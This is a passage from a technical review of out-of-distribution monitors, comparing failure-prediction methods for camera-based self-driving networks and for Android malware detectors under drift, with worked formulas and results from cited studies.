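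SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to the event. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues point out that this may be partly because the bad weather on their tracks built up gradually, so the images were already strange long before the car failed. A sudden hazard would give the monitor much less time to predict a failure.

Small objects can go undetected because the reconstruction score averages error over the whole image. The steering networks in this study used images of 66 by 200 pixels, or 13,200 pixels in total. If an obstacle covers 200 pixels and the autoencoder rebuilds it as badly as possible, the error rises by at most 200/13,200, or 0.015, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An average image would then score 0.053, still below the example threshold of 0.065. Fog can also go undetected because it removes detail, which makes the image easier to rebuild.

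Harmless detail can cause the reverse error, a false alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, note that a variational autoencoder may fail to reproduce fine details that don't affect the driving network's output. They therefore weight each pixel's error by the pixel's influence on that output, using a saliency map, an image that marks the most influential regions. This should reduce false alarms from leaves or distant buildings. But the map comes from the network that the monitor is supposed to check, so if a strange obstacle has little influence on that network's output, the weighted score may stay low.

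### Density of learned features

Pixels are a poor basis for comparing scenes, because a small shift of the camera changes almost all of them. Density methods first pass the image through a network that turns it into a feature vector f, a list of several hundred numbers that summarises its content. They then estimate how common such vectors are in the training data. A Gaussian mixture model describes the training vectors as a sum of K bell-shaped clusters, each with a weight π, a centre μ and a spread Σ:

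p(f) = π₁ N(f; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(f; μ_K, Σ_K)

The OOD score is −log p(f), which is high where training vectors are rare. A normalizing flow can describe more complicated shapes. It is a network g that learns to convert the training vectors into a standard normal distribution by reversible steps, so that

log p(f) = log N(g(f); 0, I) + log |det J|

where J is the matrix of g's derivatives and corrects for the way g stretches or squeezes space. Developers fit either model once, on the features of all the training images. On the road, the monitor extracts one feature vector per image and evaluates the formula.

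Vision foundation models are large networks already trained on broad image collections. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether these models supply good features for detecting unfamiliar images. They fitted density models to Cityscapes street images and, for the ACDC tests, to ACDC's clear-weather images as well. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor missed when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. Grounding DINO, here in its Swin-B version, finds objects that match a text description. CLIP, here in its largest ResNet version, is trained to match images with captions.

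| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO, mixture | Grounding DINO, flow | CLIP, flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 32% | 16% | 37% |
| Artificially inserted objects | 58% | 2% | 43% |
| Light synthetic fog | 79% | 36% | 67% |
| Denser synthetic fog | 17% | 0% | 21% |
| Synthetic rain, with drops on the lens | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Real fog | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| Real night | 10% | 2% | 23% |
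| Real rain | 60% | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 24% | 4% | 3% |

The monitor easily detected synthetic rain with drops on the lens, but real rain without them was among the hardest conditions to detect. A developer who tested only on synthetic rain would have badly overestimated how well the monitor detects real rain.

According to *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), light fog is inherently hard to detect because images with it differ so little from familiar ones that their density is not close to zero. Missing these images may be harmless if the driving network can handle light fog, but the density score does not measure whether it can.

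Keser and colleagues conclude that foundation models clearly outperform other sources of features, but their results support this for unfamiliar objects and not for all weather. With the same ResNet-50 architecture and a Gaussian mixture, features from a network trained on ImageNet alone reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the denser fog and 0.94 on synthetic rain, while CLIP's features reached 0.85 on both. The near-perfect results on street scenes from India are also easy to overrate, because the roads, vehicles and surroundings all differ from those in the German training images. A detector can therefore separate the two sets without recognising anything that matters for driving.

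Density also has a mathematical weakness, examined in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020), because it depends on how the data is encoded. If a feature takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often, they all have the same density. If an engineer stores the square of the feature instead, the density becomes higher near 0 than near 1, although the stored numbers describe the same images. Re-encoding the data can therefore change which images count as rare.

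With many features, the point of highest density may also be unlike any training example. Grounding DINO's vectors have 768 numbers. In a standard normal distribution with 768 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 28 units away from it. An image that the flow maps to the centre could therefore get a very low OOD score even though no training image lies near it.

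### Distance to training features

Distance methods compare a new image's features directly with those of training images. A common score is the distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

s(x) = ‖f − f₍ₖ₎‖

In the basic version, developers store the features of all training images, and the monitor searches through them each time a new frame arrives. The method assumes that images close together in feature space are alike in the ways that matter.

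Searching a large training set takes time and memory, so several methods store less. Keser and colleagues tested a score that compares f only with the average training vector, using the cosine of the angle between them. This is fast, but it fails if the training data form separate groups. Suppose half the training images are daytime images with the features (1, 0) and half are night images with the features (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5). The feature vector of an unfamiliar image, (0.7, 0.7), points in the same direction as the average, so the image gets the maximum similarity of 1, while every training image scores only 0.71. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this mistake because the new image is far from both groups.

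Cai and Koutsoukos use deep support vector data description, which trains a network φ to map all familiar images close to a fixed centre c. The score for an image x is its squared distance from that centre after mapping, ‖φ(x) − c‖². The car needs to store only the network and the centre.

A third option is to compare each new image with a few representative training images. *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) selects these "memories" so that every training image lies within a set distance of at least one. It compares images by structural similarity, which combines local brightness, contrast and correlation. The OOD score is the distance to the closest memory. The monitor can also highlight the regions where the new image differs most from that memory, such as a cyclist ahead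 when the training data contained only cars.

They tested the method on a simulated emergency braking system trained in daylight with no more than light rain. With 141 memories, it detected all 74 drives in heavy rain and raised no false alarms on 26 familiar drives. Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder method also detected all 74 but flagged two of the familiar drives. That difference could be chance, and the new method's true false-alarm rate could still be almost 11%. Its clearer advantage was speed, as it took 19 milliseconds per image and the autoencoder method took 56.

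How well a distance score detects unfamiliar images depends on the features it uses. Keser and colleagues applied a nearest-neighbour score to features from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. Its AUROC was 0.68 for real obstacles and 0.42 for synthetic rain, which is worse than chance. A simple average of cosine similarities, computed on CLIP's features, reached 0.94 on the same obstacles. A segmentation network has to distinguish road from pavement whatever the weather, so its features may contain little information about rain.

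### Disagreement among dropout samples and ensemble members

The first three families examine the image without using the steering network's response to it. Disagreement methods obtain several steering predictions for the same image and measure how much they vary. This works if the training data make the predictions agree on familiar images but allow them to differ on unfamiliar ones.

Monte Carlo dropout gets these predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training, which discourages it from relying too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it afterwards, but here they leave it on and run each image through the network many times. A deep ensemble instead consists of several networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. In both cases, the predictions y₁ to y_N have an average ȳ, which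 can serve as the steering command, and a variance, which is the OOD score:

s(x) = 1/N × Σ (y_i − ȳ)²

If five networks predict 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3 degrees, the average is 2.4 and the variance is 0.24. If they predict −5, 1, 4, 9 and 1 degrees, the average is 2, almost the same, but the variance is 20.8.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared both methods with SelfOracle on 265 failures in the Udacity simulator. One set of runs had severe weather or darkness, another had milder weather, and a third had normal sunshine but used networks with deliberately introduced training faults. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each monitor's scores in normal driving, as SelfOracle does, and checked for alarms in the last three seconds before each failure. These are averages over the three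 sets:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Recall three seconds before failure | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 84% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 84% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 samples | 37% | 92% | 83% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 64% | 12.8 ms |

The study also included ThirdEye, which scores maps of the image regions that most influence the steering. It had 88% recall but only 24% precision, and it was far slower than the other monitors.

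Ensembles did best here. Dropout predicted nearly as many failures but raised many more false alarms. Increasing the number of dropout samples from 32 to 128 didn't help, probably because more samples only give a more precise estimate of the same variance. The five-network ensemble also raised false alarms. Its precision in severe weather was 42%, compared with 100% for the ensemble of 50.

Although SelfOracle uses only images, it could sometimes detect failures caused by a faulty steering network, even in familiar weather. This is probably because the faulty network steered the car off-centre, and the view became less familiar as the car approached the edge of the road. SelfOracle's recall was 82% one second before failure, 49% at two seconds and 41% at three. The ensemble of five had a recall of 81% at three seconds.

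The ensembles' success does not quite show that a network's own uncertainty predicts its failures. The runs came from an existing collection, but Grewal and colleagues trained new networks to produce the uncertainty scores, so the scores did not come from the networks that drove off the road. The comparison also favours the new methods somewhat, because they tried 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles and reported the best three of each. They chose every monitor's threshold by its results on the same test runs.

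An ensemble fails when all its members make the same mistake, which can happen because they share training data and design. Cai and Koutsoukos tested their detectors on an attack that uses lines painted on the road to divert a self-driving car. If every member of an ensemble has learned to follow painted lines, they may all agree on the wrong path.

Each DAVE-2 network in the study took up only about 4.7 megabytes, so running five of them took little computation. But five copies of a large modern planner would need about five times the computation of one, unless they shared some of their layers.

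### Why studies rank the detectors differently

A benchmark presented at the AST 2026 software-testing conference compared nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. The detectors used reconstruction, density, distance or generative adversarial network (GAN) methods. In a GAN, one network learns to produce realistic images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The unfamiliar images came from three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks. Distance-based detectors gave the best and most consistent results overall, with density-based ones close behind. Reconstruction and GAN methods varied more and became less reliable under attacks and complex changes.

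This ranking contradicts SelfOracle's, in which the distance-based DeepRoad had the lowest AUROC. Much of the difference comes from how Stocco, Calzana and colleagues implemented DeepRoad. Their version reduced each image's features to three numbers, compared them with those of a small sample of the training set (3,000 images), and averaged the 500 smallest distances. A familiar scene that appears in only 50 of the sampled images would still get a high score, because most of the 500 would show other scenes. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about distance methods that keep more detailed features and use only the closest examples.

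The studies also score detectors differently. The AST benchmark measures how well a detector distinguishes altered images from originals, so an alarm in drizzle is correct even if the car drives perfectly. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues count the same alarm as false unless a failure follows. A distance score that reacts to every change in the weather could therefore rank first in one study and do badly in the other.

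Even SelfOracle's own precision depends on the counting rule. It was 32% at the 1% threshold in the original study, but Grewal and colleagues report 72% in severe weather at the same setting. Their method section describes counting false alarms only on sunny laps, whereas the original study also counted alarms in bad weather that the car survived. (Elsewhere they write that they measured precision in anomalous conditions, so the exact rule is unclear.)

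Neither the AST benchmark nor Keser and colleagues' comparison includes ensembles, and Grewal and colleagues tested no density or distance methods, so it is still unclear whether an ensemble of steering networks predicts failures better than a nearest-neighbour score with good features. Finding out would require testing both on the same closed-loop runs.

### Adversarial patterns and ageing cameras

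Adversarial attacks are hard to detect because attackers can change the network's output while barely changing the image. *AD$^2$* (2026) recorded three-camera footage from a simulated car under three attacks. Images from Poltergeist, an attack that blurs the picture, were visibly separate from the clean images, but images from the other two attacks overlapped with the clean ones. A detector that flags only unusual images would probably catch Poltergeist but miss many of the images from the other two attacks.

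Experiments from 2024 on sensor degradation, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur found weaknesses in every OOD method tested. Even changes to single pixels, like those that appear as a sensor ages, could noticeably alter a detector's performance.

Under the reconstruction formula, a pixel stuck at full brightness in a 66 by 200 pixel image directly adds at most 1/13,200, or about 0.00008, to the score. But a neural network's response need not be proportional to the size of a change, so the faulty pixel could have a much larger effect on the reconstruction or the features. Tests of an installed monitor should therefore include images with stuck pixels and dirt on the lens, as well as bad weather.

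### Conformal p-values

The raw scores of different detectors have no common scale. An autoencoder error of 0.05 or a feature distance of 12 is meaningless unless it is compared with the scores of familiar images. SelfOracle makes this comparison by fitting a gamma curve, which gives the wrong threshold if the curve fits badly, while a conformal p-value can be computed without fitting a curve.

Developers first set aside some familiar images, called the calibration set, that they do not use to train the detector. They compute and store the OOD scores of these n images. For a new image with score s, the monitor then calculates

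p = (number of calibration scores ≥ s, plus 1) / (n + 1)

If 2 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03.

The plus ones count the new image itself. If that image is familiar, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores (ignoring ties), so the chance that it ranks among the top three is 3 in 100. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.03 will therefore flag at most 3% of familiar images on average. This limit holds for any OOD score, though a poor score will still miss unfamiliar images. A p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that the image has a 3% chance of being familiar, because that chance also depends on how often unfamiliar images occur.

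The size of the calibration set limits how small p can be. With 99 scores, the minimum is 1/100, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 scores. Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the plus ones, so p in the example would be 2/99, or about 0.02. For an image stranger than all the calibration images, their formula gives p = 0, which would mean that a familiar image could never score that high.

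### Consecutive frames and sequence methods

The 3% guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. They would be exchangeable if each image came from a separate random moment of driving. But a camera recording at 20 frames per second takes nearly identical images in a row, so if a long shadow makes one look unusual, it probably makes the next 19 look unusual too.

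Treating each frame as new evidence would therefore be a mistake. Suppose four consecutive frames have p-values of 0.03, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.05. Fisher's method, which assumes independent tests, combines them into a p-value of about 0.0006. If the frames are near-copies, they provide hardly more evidence than one frame, so the combined p-value makes the evidence for an alarm look much stronger than it is.

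Yang and colleagues use the harmonic mean instead:

p_window = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_n)

For the four frames, this gives 4/128.3, or 0.031. The monitor compares the result with a critical value that depends on the window length and the desired false alarm rate. The method does not require the p-values to be independent. It also dilutes the effect of a single odd frame. For example, in a window of six frames, one p-value of 0.01 and five of 0.5 combine to about 0.055.

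Each p-value must still be valid by itself, which depends on how developers choose the calibration set. If they shuffle individual frames before splitting them, as Cai and Koutsoukos do, near-copies of the training frames can end up in the calibration set. The calibration scores are then too low, so familiar images from a new drive may look strange by comparison. Yang and colleagues avoid this by assigning whole drives to either training or calibration. But their training data contain only 33 drives, so even thousands of calibration frames would represent only a few independent examples of normal driving.

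Cai and Koutsoukos track evidence that the images are unfamiliar with a martingale, a running score updated with each p-value. In a simple version, each p-value multiplies the score by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. Their method averages over many such scores, so developers don't have to choose one. If the p-values were independent and valid, the score would not grow on average while the images remained familiar.

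Their autoencoder version samples several reconstructions of each image, computes a p-value for each and combines them into a martingale value M_t for frame t. It then keeps a cumulative sum,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + M_t − δ)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold τ. The constant δ makes the sum fall back after an isolated high value. With δ = 6 and τ = 20, for example, values of 12, 14 and 15 in a row raise the sum to 6, 14 and then 23, which triggers an alarm. A single 12 followed by a 1 raises it to 6 and then lets it drop to 1.

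Their other version applies the martingale to a sliding window of recent frames, and they advise choosing the window length based on how strongly successive scores are correlated. In the simulated braking tests, they report very few false alarms and a detection delay of less than a second. But they acknowledge that the p-values in both versions are not independent, so the false alarm rate is not guaranteed. Developers therefore have to set τ using the alarms raised on recorded normal drives.

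## Detecting unfamiliar apps

The OOD scores in the previous section are computed from camera images, whereas an app scanner usually starts from a long list of ones and zeros. This makes it harder to measure how unfamiliar an app is, and the list may leave out some of what is new about the app.

### Sparse features and a fixed vocabulary

Most entries in a Drebin-style vector are zero, because an app contains only a few of the strings on the list. A plain distance, such as the number of positions where two vectors differ, can mislead because it measures the apps' size more than their behaviour. If a small app contains 50 of the listed strings and a large one contains 300, their vectors differ in at least 250 positions, even if the large app includes every string in the small one. Two small apps with 50 strings each and none in common differ in only 100.

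A more basic problem is that the vector has no position for strings outside the detector's vocabulary, such as function calls that Android introduces after training, so no OOD score computed from the vector can detect them. The vocabulary also leaves out many older strings. *McNdroid*, for example, kept only 2,390 of the 501,525 attributes in its 2013 training apps.

Some methods partly address this problem. *McNdroid* uses feature hashing for its sandbox features, a formula that assigns any string, old or new, to one of a fixed number of positions. A new network address then changes the vector, though it shares its position with unrelated strings. Tran and colleagues use a language model to turn the code of each function in an app into a numerical summary. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar groups of malware, but it requires readable code, which isn't available for every function. A scanner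 could also count the strings that aren't on its list. The list omits most rare strings on purpose, so nearly every app will contain some unlisted strings, and the count is informative only when compared with the counts for familiar apps.

Malicious examples are also scarce. If a developer sets aside 1,000 apps to calibrate a score and 10% of them are malicious, every comparison with known malware uses only those 100 apps. Malware authors have a reason to make their apps look ordinary, and Li, Qiu and colleagues found that a detector's uncertainty did not reliably expose disguised malware.

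### Entropy and calibration error

The simplest score for an app is the detector's uncertainty. Li, Qiu and colleagues measured it mainly by entropy, which needs no label. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 for a malware probability of 0.5, 0.47 for 0.9 and 0.08 for 0.99. Entropy is a useful warning only if the probabilities are realistic.

A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the apps to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are malicious. To measure how far it falls short, testers sort the apps into bins by predicted probability and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

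ECE = Σ (n_s / N) × |share of malware in bin s − average predicted probability in bin s|

n_s is the number of apps in bin s, and N is the total number of apps. Suppose 900 apps have an average predicted probability of 1%, but 2% of them are malicious. Another 100 have an average predicted probability of 95%, but only 80% of them are malicious. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 0.024. It looks small because most apps are in the bin with the small error, even though the probabilities for the suspicious apps are off by 15 points.

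The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood have the same problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer (1 for malware, 0 for benign). The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log of the probability given to the correct answer, so confident mistakes increase it sharply. To give the classes equal weight, Li, Qiu and colleagues also calculated both measures for each class separately and averaged the two results. On the Drebin test apps, plain DeepDrebin's negative log-likelihood was 0.100 over all apps but 0.329 with the classes weighted equally.

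The unweighted ECE is a modified ECE that gives every bin the same weight. This raises the error in the example to 0.08, but it does not balance the classes, and a nearly empty bin counts as much as one with thousands of apps. The class-balanced Brier score is therefore the safer summary. On Drebin, an ensemble of DeepDrebin networks had a better class-balanced Brier score than a single network but a worse unweighted ECE (0.160 against 0.104).

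### Twenty-four detectors on a second collection

Li, Qiu and colleagues built four kinds of detector: DeepDrebin, MultimodalNN, DeepDroid and Droidetec. MultimodalNN combines five kinds of features, including permissions, strings and machine instructions, and uses how often each feature occurs. DeepDroid reads an app's instructions in order, and Droidetec reads the sequence of function calls.

Each detector had six versions. The plain version had no calibration. Temperature scaling rescales the network's raw output before converting it to a probability, which makes the confidence less extreme without changing any classification. Variational Bayesian inference (VBI) learns a bell curve for each weight instead of a single value, then averages ten predictions, each made with weights drawn from those curves. The other three were dropout sampling, an ensemble of ten networks, and an ensemble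 that counts some members' predictions more than others'.

All 24 detectors trained on Drebin apps, and their accuracy on held-out Drebin apps ranged only from 98.15% to 99.44%. On 12,723 apps from VirusShare, 97% of them malicious, accuracy was much lower and varied far more:

| Calibration method | DeepDrebin | MultimodalNN | DeepDroid | Droidetec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.96% | 69.02% | 52.85% | 59.98% |
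| Temperature scaling | 63.96% | 69.02% | 52.85% | 59.98% |
| Dropout sampling | 74.39% | 64.38% | 65.50% | 64.99% |
| VBI | 82.69% | 58.17% | 56.57% | 65.30% |
| Ensemble | 61.76% | 72.66% | 56.57% | 63.83% |
| Weighted ensemble | 59.49% | 61.73% | 64.11% | 62.26% |

VBI raised DeepDrebin's accuracy by almost 19 points. Together with the published balanced accuracies, this implies that the detector caught about 82% of the malware, up from 63%, while still flagging about 8% of the benign apps. That is a real improvement, but the sample's 340 benign apps are too few to detect a small rise in false positives. On Drebin, which has thousands of benign apps, VBI raised DeepDrebin's false positive rate from 0.31% to 0.83%. VBI apparently made the detector more likely to flag apps, which improves accuracy on a collection that is almost all malware.

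VBI had the opposite effect on MultimodalNN, which then caught about 57% of VirusShare malware, down from about 68%, and flagged about 3% of benign apps, down from about 7%. Li, Qiu and colleagues note that VBI depends on suitable starting assumptions about the weights, so it is hard to apply effectively to every model.

No method helped all four detectors, and the Drebin results did not indicate which combination would do best on VirusShare. DeepDrebin with VBI, which did best there, scored 98.88% on Drebin, below the plain version's 99.28%, so a developer without labelled VirusShare apps would have had no reason to choose it. The most accurate combination on Drebin, MultimodalNN with a weighted ensemble, reached only 61.73% on VirusShare.

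Even with VBI, the best method, DeepDrebin was poorly calibrated on VirusShare. Plain DeepDrebin's ECE rose from 0.006 on Drebin to 0.359 on VirusShare. VBI reduced the VirusShare figure to 0.210, so the predicted probabilities were still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

### What rejection leaves among the apps kept

A scanner can withhold its verdict on apps with uncertain predictions and quarantine them until an analyst reviews them. To test this approach as apps change, Li, Qiu and colleagues trained their detectors on AndroZoo apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. They rejected apps whose predictions had entropy above a threshold and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was high for the most certain predictions but fell steeply as they raised the threshold and accepted less certain ones, especially for DeepDroid and Droidetec. Uncertainty therefore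 helped identify errors, but most of the detectors gave most apps low entropy even though their accuracy had dropped considerably.

Rejecting uncertain predictions can make a detector's accuracy misleading, as it did for MultimodalNN with VBI. Without rejection, this detector withstood the change over time best, though its balanced accuracy was only about 80%. When the researchers kept only its certain predictions, its accuracy was very good but its balanced accuracy was not. Among the apps it was sure of, it classified most of the benign ones correctly but got much of the malware wrong. Its balanced accuracy improved only as the rejection threshold approached 0.9, where a scanner rejects only apps with a malware probability between about 0.32 and 0.68. Many of its correct detections were uncertain, so a stricter threshold would have removed them.

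A detector can have high accuracy and still miss many malicious apps. In a worked example, 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious. The detector catches 60 of these, misses 40, and wrongly flags 20 benign apps, so its accuracy is 94%. Analysts have time to check 100 apps.

Score A picks out borderline cases. It rejects 25 malicious apps that the detector caught, 10 malicious apps that the detector missed, 10 benign apps that the detector flagged as malicious, and 55 benign apps that the detector classified correctly. Score B rejects only apps that the detector called benign, of which 20 were malicious and 80 were harmless.

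| | No rejection | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of apps rejected | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy on apps kept | 94.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| F1 on apps kept | 66.7% | 63.6% | 75.0% |
| Malware passed as benign among apps kept | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Benign apps flagged among apps kept | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Malware caught, including by analysts | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Both scores give the same accuracy and reject the same share of apps, but score A lets through 30 malicious apps and score B lets through 20. However, score A halves the number of benign apps that the scanner wrongly flags. Score A also lowers the F1 score on the apps kept, because it sends 25 correct detections to quarantine. Those detections aren't lost if analysts recognize the quarantined apps as malicious, so a lower F1 score on the apps kept doesn't mean the whole system has become worse.

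Comparisons between scores should also hold the share of apps rejected constant. Temperature scaling rescales every output by the same factor, so it cannot change which of two apps is more uncertain, apart from ties caused by rounding. It does raise the entropies, so the same threshold rejects more apps. On VirusShare, temperature scaling brought DeepDrebin's accuracy to almost 100% at the strictest entropy thresholds, but rejecting the same number of apps by the unscaled detector's uncertainty would give nearly the same result.

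### Transcend and Transcendent

A malware probability measures how likely an app is to be malware rather than benign, so it can be high for an app that resembles neither class. Transcend, a system from 2017, instead compares a new app with past members of its predicted class. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) explains why this works and presents a more practical successor, Transcendent.

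When the detector labels an app malicious, Transcendent calculates a nonconformity score, which should be higher the worse the app fits that class. It then compares this score with those of known malicious apps to get a conformal p-value, which Barbero and colleagues call the app's credibility. Transcendent quarantines the app if its credibility is below the threshold for malicious predictions. Benign predictions have their own threshold. Transcendent chooses the two thresholds by trying random pairs on labelled calibration apps and keeping the pair that gives the highest F1 score on the accepted apps while rejecting less than 15%.

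The original Transcend retrained the detector once for every training app, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on the new study's data. Transcendent's fastest version, which took 11.5 hours, sets aside one group of apps for calibration. Another version, which took about 36 hours of processor time, divides the training apps into ten parts, calibrates on each part in turn and takes a majority vote.

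Barbero and colleagues trained the linear Drebin detector on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, its F1 score averaged over time (the AUT) was 0.44 with one split and 0.48 with ten. On the apps that Transcendent accepted, the AUT was 0.76 and 0.95. Rejecting apps by the detector's output probability instead gave only 0.39 and 0.53.

An F1 score of 0.95 on the accepted apps does not show how much malware is among them. If a system quarantines 80 of 100 malicious apps and classifies everything else correctly, its F1 score on the accepted apps is 1, but analysts still have to identify the 80 it quarantined.

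Barbero and colleagues also report an F1 score of zero on the rejected apps for two versions of the method, and conclude that the detector would have misclassified all of them. That doesn't follow, because F1 ignores benign apps that a detector classifies correctly. Score B in the example above also has an F1 score of zero on its rejected apps, although the detector was right about 80 of the 100. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, whereas the similar Drebin detector that Kan and colleagues tested over the same years made about 11 errors a day, so more than half of the apps Transcendent rejected had probably been classified correctly. Reviewing 26 apps a day may still be acceptable, since Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80.

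The advantage over output probabilities may come less from the p-values themselves than from the choice of thresholds. For the linear detector, the nonconformity score measures how close an app is to the boundary between the classes. Output probabilities normally depend on the same distance, so with a single split both methods should rank the apps within each class in the same order. The p-values are spread more evenly between 0 and 1, which probably made good thresholds easier to find.

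Using closeness to the boundary also makes Transcendent accept some unfamiliar apps. An app that contains strings with large weights lies far from the boundary, so it gets a high credibility even if it is unlike the known apps. A measure of fit based on distance to known apps could avoid this.

The new test was at least more realistic than the original, in which the researchers imitated drift by combining two collections. The gap between training and test malware, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence as in Barbero and colleagues' work, was 697 in the original test and averaged 190 in the new one. The smaller gap makes unfamiliar apps harder to detect.

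### CADE's learned distance

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, argue that Transcend depends too heavily on its measure of fit, and that ordinary distances fail on long, sparse vectors. Their system learns a distance from labelled examples by training an autoencoder on the apps' vectors. In addition to the reconstruction error, the training penalises pairs of apps in proportion to

d² if they belong to the same class, and max(0, m − d)² if they do not

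where d is the distance between the autoencoder's codes for the two apps and m is a chosen margin. This pulls members of a class together and pushes different classes at least m apart.

CADE then finds each class's centre and the distances of its members from that centre. For a new app at distance d, it calculates

A = |d − median distance| / MAD

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much the members' distances typically vary. The OOD score is the smallest A over all classes, and CADE flags the app if this exceeds 3.5. Suppose a class has a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2. An app at distance 2.0 scores 5, so CADE flags it if it fits no other class better. An app at distance 1.5 scores 2.5 and passes. Because of the absolute value, an app at distance 0.1 scores 4.5, so CADE could flag it for being unusually close to the centre.

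CADE also identifies the features that make an app unusual by searching for a small set that most affects the app's distance from the nearest class. For example, if changing one permission to the value typical of that class cut the distance from 8 to 3, while changing another cut it only to 7.9, the first permission would better explain why the app is unusual. Methods that explain a classifier's decision are less suited to this task because they usually need many examples on both sides of the decision boundary, and a new malware family may have only a few.

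In tests on Android malware and network attacks, CADE detected members of unseen classes with an average F1 score of at least 0.96. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tested CADE on Windows malware from a security company. After training on 10 malware families, it reached an F1 score of 0.95 in a test that included 160 unseen families.

These scores measure whether CADE detects a new family, not whether a scanner can distinguish malware from harmless apps. In the Android test, the researchers left one family out of the training data and treated its members as unfamiliar. Yang, Guo and colleagues say they focus mainly on new classes, so the results are less informative about gradual changes within a known family. The fixed vocabulary also remains a problem. According to the supplement to *CADE* (2021), the Android vectors included only strings that occurred in the training data, and the researchers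 then discarded those that varied least, reducing the number from between 5,055 and 7,296 to about 1,000. The discarded strings could include a rare one that would have identified a new family.

Another criticism, made in *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024), is that the separate autoencoder can miss patterns the deployed detector relies on, and so overlook changes that matter to that detector. Barbero and colleagues object that Yang, Guo and colleagues compared CADE with Transcend using an arbitrary measure of fit and without Transcend's thresholds. They suggest combining the two methods, with CADE's distance as the measure of fit.

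### AURORA and confidence under drift

Rejection works only if wrong predictions tend to get less confident scores than correct ones. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, test whether this still holds as apps change. Their evaluation framework is called AURORA, and its 2026 version compares sixteen confidence scores. (Cavallaro also worked on Transcend and Transcendent.)

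AURORA measures how well a detector's confidence score ranks its errors, because good calibration is not enough. If a detector is right about 92% of apps and reports 92% confidence for every one, its average confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but nobody can use the score to tell which apps to reject.

The main test uses Hypercube, a corpus of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 with a realistic share of malware. Each detector trained on the apps from 2021. Every month after that, it received labels for 400 of the apps with its least certain predictions and trained on them. To simulate quarantine, Herzog and colleagues set a threshold each month that would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. The table shows average results for July 2022 to December 2024. The last column gives the AUROC for errors in the first and last six months. This is the probability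 that a wrong prediction gets a more uncertain score than a correct one.

| Detector and score | F1, all apps | F1, apps kept | Errors among the 400 most uncertain apps | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, output probability | 38.5% | 31.1% | 30.3% | 0.72 → 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin, Transcendent with five splits | 38.4% | 45.4% | 26.7% | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| HCC, output probability | 39.1% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 0.64 → 0.65 |
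| HCC, comparison with similar training apps | 39.1% | 43.2% | 17.2% | 0.62 → 0.48 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 42.5% | 18.0% | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| DRMD, output probability | 43.5% | 43.6% | 30.6% | 0.74 → 0.62 |

HCC learns to place similar apps close together, and DRMD learns to classify and reject apps at the same time.

With every score, the 400 most uncertain apps included less than a third of a month's errors. Choosing 400 apps at random would have captured 11.7%, so the best scores captured about 2.6 times as many errors as random selection. A detector with a typical error rate of 8.1% would make about 275 errors in a month with 3,400 new apps. If a score captured 30.6% of them, analysts would review about 84 errors, and the other 191 would be among the apps they didn't review.

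CADE's distance was poor at predicting the detector's errors. Among the 1% of apps that CADE rated closest to a familiar group, the detector misclassified 16.8%, twice the usual error rate. The method assumes that such apps are less likely than average to be misclassified. This result is consistent with CADE's success at recognising new families, because the detector can misclassify an app that belongs to a known family.

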